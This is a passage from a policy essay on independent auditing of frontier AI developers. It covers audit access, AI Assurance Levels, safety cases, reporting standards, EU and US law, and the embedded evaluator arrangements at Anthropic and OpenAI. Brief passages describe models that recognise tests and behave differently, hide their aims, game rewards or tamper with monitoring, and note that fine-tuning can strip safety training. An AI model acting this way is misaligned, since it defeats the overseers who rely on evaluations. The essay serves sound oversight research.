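| Public documents | Compare the claim with the published tests and earlier promises | Unpublished tests, and errors in the published ones |
| Queries to the model | Look for prompts that draw harmful answers | Rare failures, and knowledge the model has but doesn't reveal |
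| The inside of the model | Retrain it to stop refusing, then see what it knows | Tests the company ran but didn't report, and other models in use |
| Company records and staff | Find unreported tests, and learn how managers decided on the release | Whatever the company conceals or nobody wrote down |

An auditor can't rule out every failure through queries alone, however many she runs. She also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters if somebody steals the model or gets around the filter. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

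*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query tests as the minimum every audit should include, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system and work the same way whatever is inside it. This fits with Casper and colleagues' view that query tests alone are insufficient. But the paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

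Auditors can attack a model more efficiently when they have access to its internals. They can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer and follow the most promising ones, while an auditor who can only query the model has to guess. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models, whose weights anyone can examine, and then worked on the closed ones. Attackers may therefore already use methods that a company denies its own auditors.

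Retraining can reveal knowledge that a model's normal answers don't show. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. If the retrained model gives working instructions for a weapon, it probably had most of the knowledge already. If it still can't, that failure is better evidence than a refusal that the model lacks the ability.

Auditors can also study a model's internal signals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no program could detect from the chatbot's internal signals whether the user had said he was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this behavior than any set of sample conversations. These methods are still imperfect, though, and can miss a signal that is there.

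### Why auditors need records and staff

Even full access to a model doesn't show how its developer uses it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that checking the final version before release could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that companies often run their internal models with safeguards off, so published tests may not represent how they use the models (quoted in Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

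METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of a wider review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to add and helps readers judge how much a public version leaves out.

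Access is of limited use without time. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI with only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged in their report was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

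Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest software that lets auditors run calculations on a model without copying it, secure rooms at the company's offices, and confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors. The software is immature, and a badly designed version could let somebody reconstruct the model. Nuclear inspection shows that on-site access to sensitive facilities is possible, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Three of the paper's writers worked at Apollo Research, which benefits from wider access, but the technical arguments don't depend on their affiliation.

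### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much work supports its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Its lead writer, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
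|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through queries with filters on and off, plus some internal documents and interviews | "In three weeks of testing, we found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out; documents that don't match practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, partly from inside, plus logs, incident records and staff in several departments | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs |
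| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model and any decision, with continuous monitoring | "The company ran no undisclosed training above the agreed size" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

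An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought the technology might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon.

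Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are about $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. A company that released six models a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year for AAL-1 audits of all six. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might not.

AAL-2 depends heavily on sampling. If a company reports 100 internal tests and has misreported five of them, an auditor who repeats ten at random has a 58% chance of missing all five:

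(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

She would have to repeat 45 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. She can do better by choosing the tests that mattered most to the release, or those where the company had most to gain from a good result. But if the company helps choose the sample, the calculation no longer holds.

Audits at higher assurance levels are better at ruling out deception by a company than problems the company doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit could still leave unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. An honest company could therefore give its auditors all its records for years without anyone learning whether its model recognises tests and hides its aims. The proposal also calls for audit conclusions to expire when the system changes, since an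 audit can become misleading within days.

### Safety cases and what they can hide

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for advanced AI. The developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted even though it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe.

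For a claim that a model can't help a novice take over a company's network, the developer might argue:

1. The list of attack methods covers the realistic ones.
2. The tests are no harder for the model than those attacks would be.
3. The testers brought out as much ability as a determined attacker could.
4. The model failed the tests by a large enough margin.

Each line needs its own evidence, so a critic who doubts the third could ask for tests on a retrained version of the model. But a company can give weak evidence for every line, such as "our experts considered the list complete" for the first and "we used standard prompts" for the third, and the document would still look finished.

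A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

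An independent reviewer with access to the evidence can make it harder for a company to get away with such paperwork. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers can follow how its judgement changed. METR still depended on what Anthropic chose to provide.

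### STREAM and the limits of a reporting standard

Reporting standards are narrower in scope and set out what a developer should disclose about each test. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM (*A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template.

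Under STREAM, a company should report how a test relates to a realistic threat, how its makers built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, how the model and people scored, and how the company interpreted the results. The human scores are especially helpful because a model's score of 60% on virology questions means little alone, but would be worrying if specialists averaged 40%.

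A company could follow such a standard closely and still use a poor test. Its disclosure would be complete even if it reported that its 400 prompts were near-copies of each other, that it tried each one only once and that it never checked its grader. An informed reader would know to discount the result, which is an improvement on a vague system card. But most readers aren't experts, and might take "complies with STREAM" to mean that the model is safe.

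The standard also can't show whether the answers are true. An AAL-2 auditor could check them by repeating some of the tests. The company could leave dangerous details out of the public report and show them only to the auditor.

### What the law can compel

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate serious risks across the EU, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

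Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face up to €600 million. This is a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the Commission is allowed, not required, to test each model, and developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

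The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a routine check. Developers that sign its safety chapter must generally have independent assessors test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified assessor. The second exception is realistic while few organisations can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

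American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside assessors took part in their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Officials can use such reports to decide what to investigate, but the reports don't ensure that a qualified person examines the evidence.

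On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press called an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty under it for hiring a weak auditor or none at all.

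Weak verification extends beyond America and Europe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Most had made good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

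### METR's access at Anthropic

Of the two companies, Anthropic has so far given an outside team wider access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

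Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. About two days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

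Other assessors have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where assessors have a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers told that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model should therefore check which tier those evaluators were in.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can publish criticism, but it can't order the company to stop.

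### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ widely:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
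- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward. The pilot could therefore provide evidence on construct validity that outsiders almost never get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

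OpenAI's outside assessors work under considerable limits. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and choose which staff Apollo may speak with. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where staff may discuss problems that never reach a formal report.

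OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right, because the pilots could produce better evidence than a system card but still give assessors much less access than an employee has.

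The table compares the arrangements that involve outside testing.

| Scheme | Access | Who chooses the assessors | Criteria | Possible consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, model and source code | The Commission | Duties in the AI Act | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| White House accord | For the companies to arrange | The companies | No binding test | No legal penalty |
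| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of risk assessment staff | Anthropic | METR's own view of the risks | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's pilots | Different for each assessor | OpenAI | Questions agreed with each assessor | Public criticism |

METR's work at Anthropic has much in common with AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues define it. Transluce's six-week pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit, though its access to internal tests is deeper than AAL-1 in one area. None of the voluntary schemes gives assessors AAL-3's authority to examine anything they want.

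### Would compulsory audits certify things nobody can measure?

The main objection to compulsory audits is that the law could require them before the science can support them. If models must have safety certificates from next January, auditors will have to issue them against some set of criteria. Without a reliable test for hidden aims in a model, they may instead check that the company has a policy on hidden aims. The certificate would then give the state's approval to weak evidence. New York City's audits of hiring software went wrong even though they used much simpler statistics, and the EU had to delay its rules on high-risk AI partly because the standards were late.

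The objection is strongest against laws that require a passing result. A law can instead require an examination and publication of its findings. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, released the version it tested and followed its own procedures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising audits this way, with assessors trying to verify or disprove particular safety claims. A report could then state that one claim was confirmed at AAL-2, another was false, and a third can't be tested yet.

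Financial auditors have long been able to withhold an opinion when they can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts. Investors treat this "disclaimer of opinion" as a warning. METR did something similar in June 2026 when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and said none of them was robust. An audit law could protect this option by forbidding auditors to treat missing evidence as a pass.

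The law would still have to set the consequences of a disclaimer. If there are none, companies will keep releasing models despite disclaimers. If a disclaimer always blocks release, the rule could amount to a ban on general-purpose AI, since nobody can certify such a model for every use. A regulator could instead allow only the uses supported by good evidence, or require extra safeguards until someone can run a better test. How much to restrict a model of unknown risk is a political decision that an auditor can't make.

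Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Liability is limited, though, because lawsuits come after the harm and can't recover more than a company has. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage will pay at most a tenth of it.

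Certification can weaken this incentive if it protects companies in court. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use certification as a defence against injury claims. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to accept strict checks. But developers would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the design depends on whether the state is willing to remove bad certifiers.

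Accreditation could make that easier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors often pick audits that look risky, so the overall rate may be lower. Even so, accreditation doesn't make audits reliable by itself, but without the inspections investors would know much less about the failures.

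An accreditor for AI could also test auditors on models with planted dangers and publish how many each auditor found. An auditor who found only two out of ten should not certify that a model is safe.
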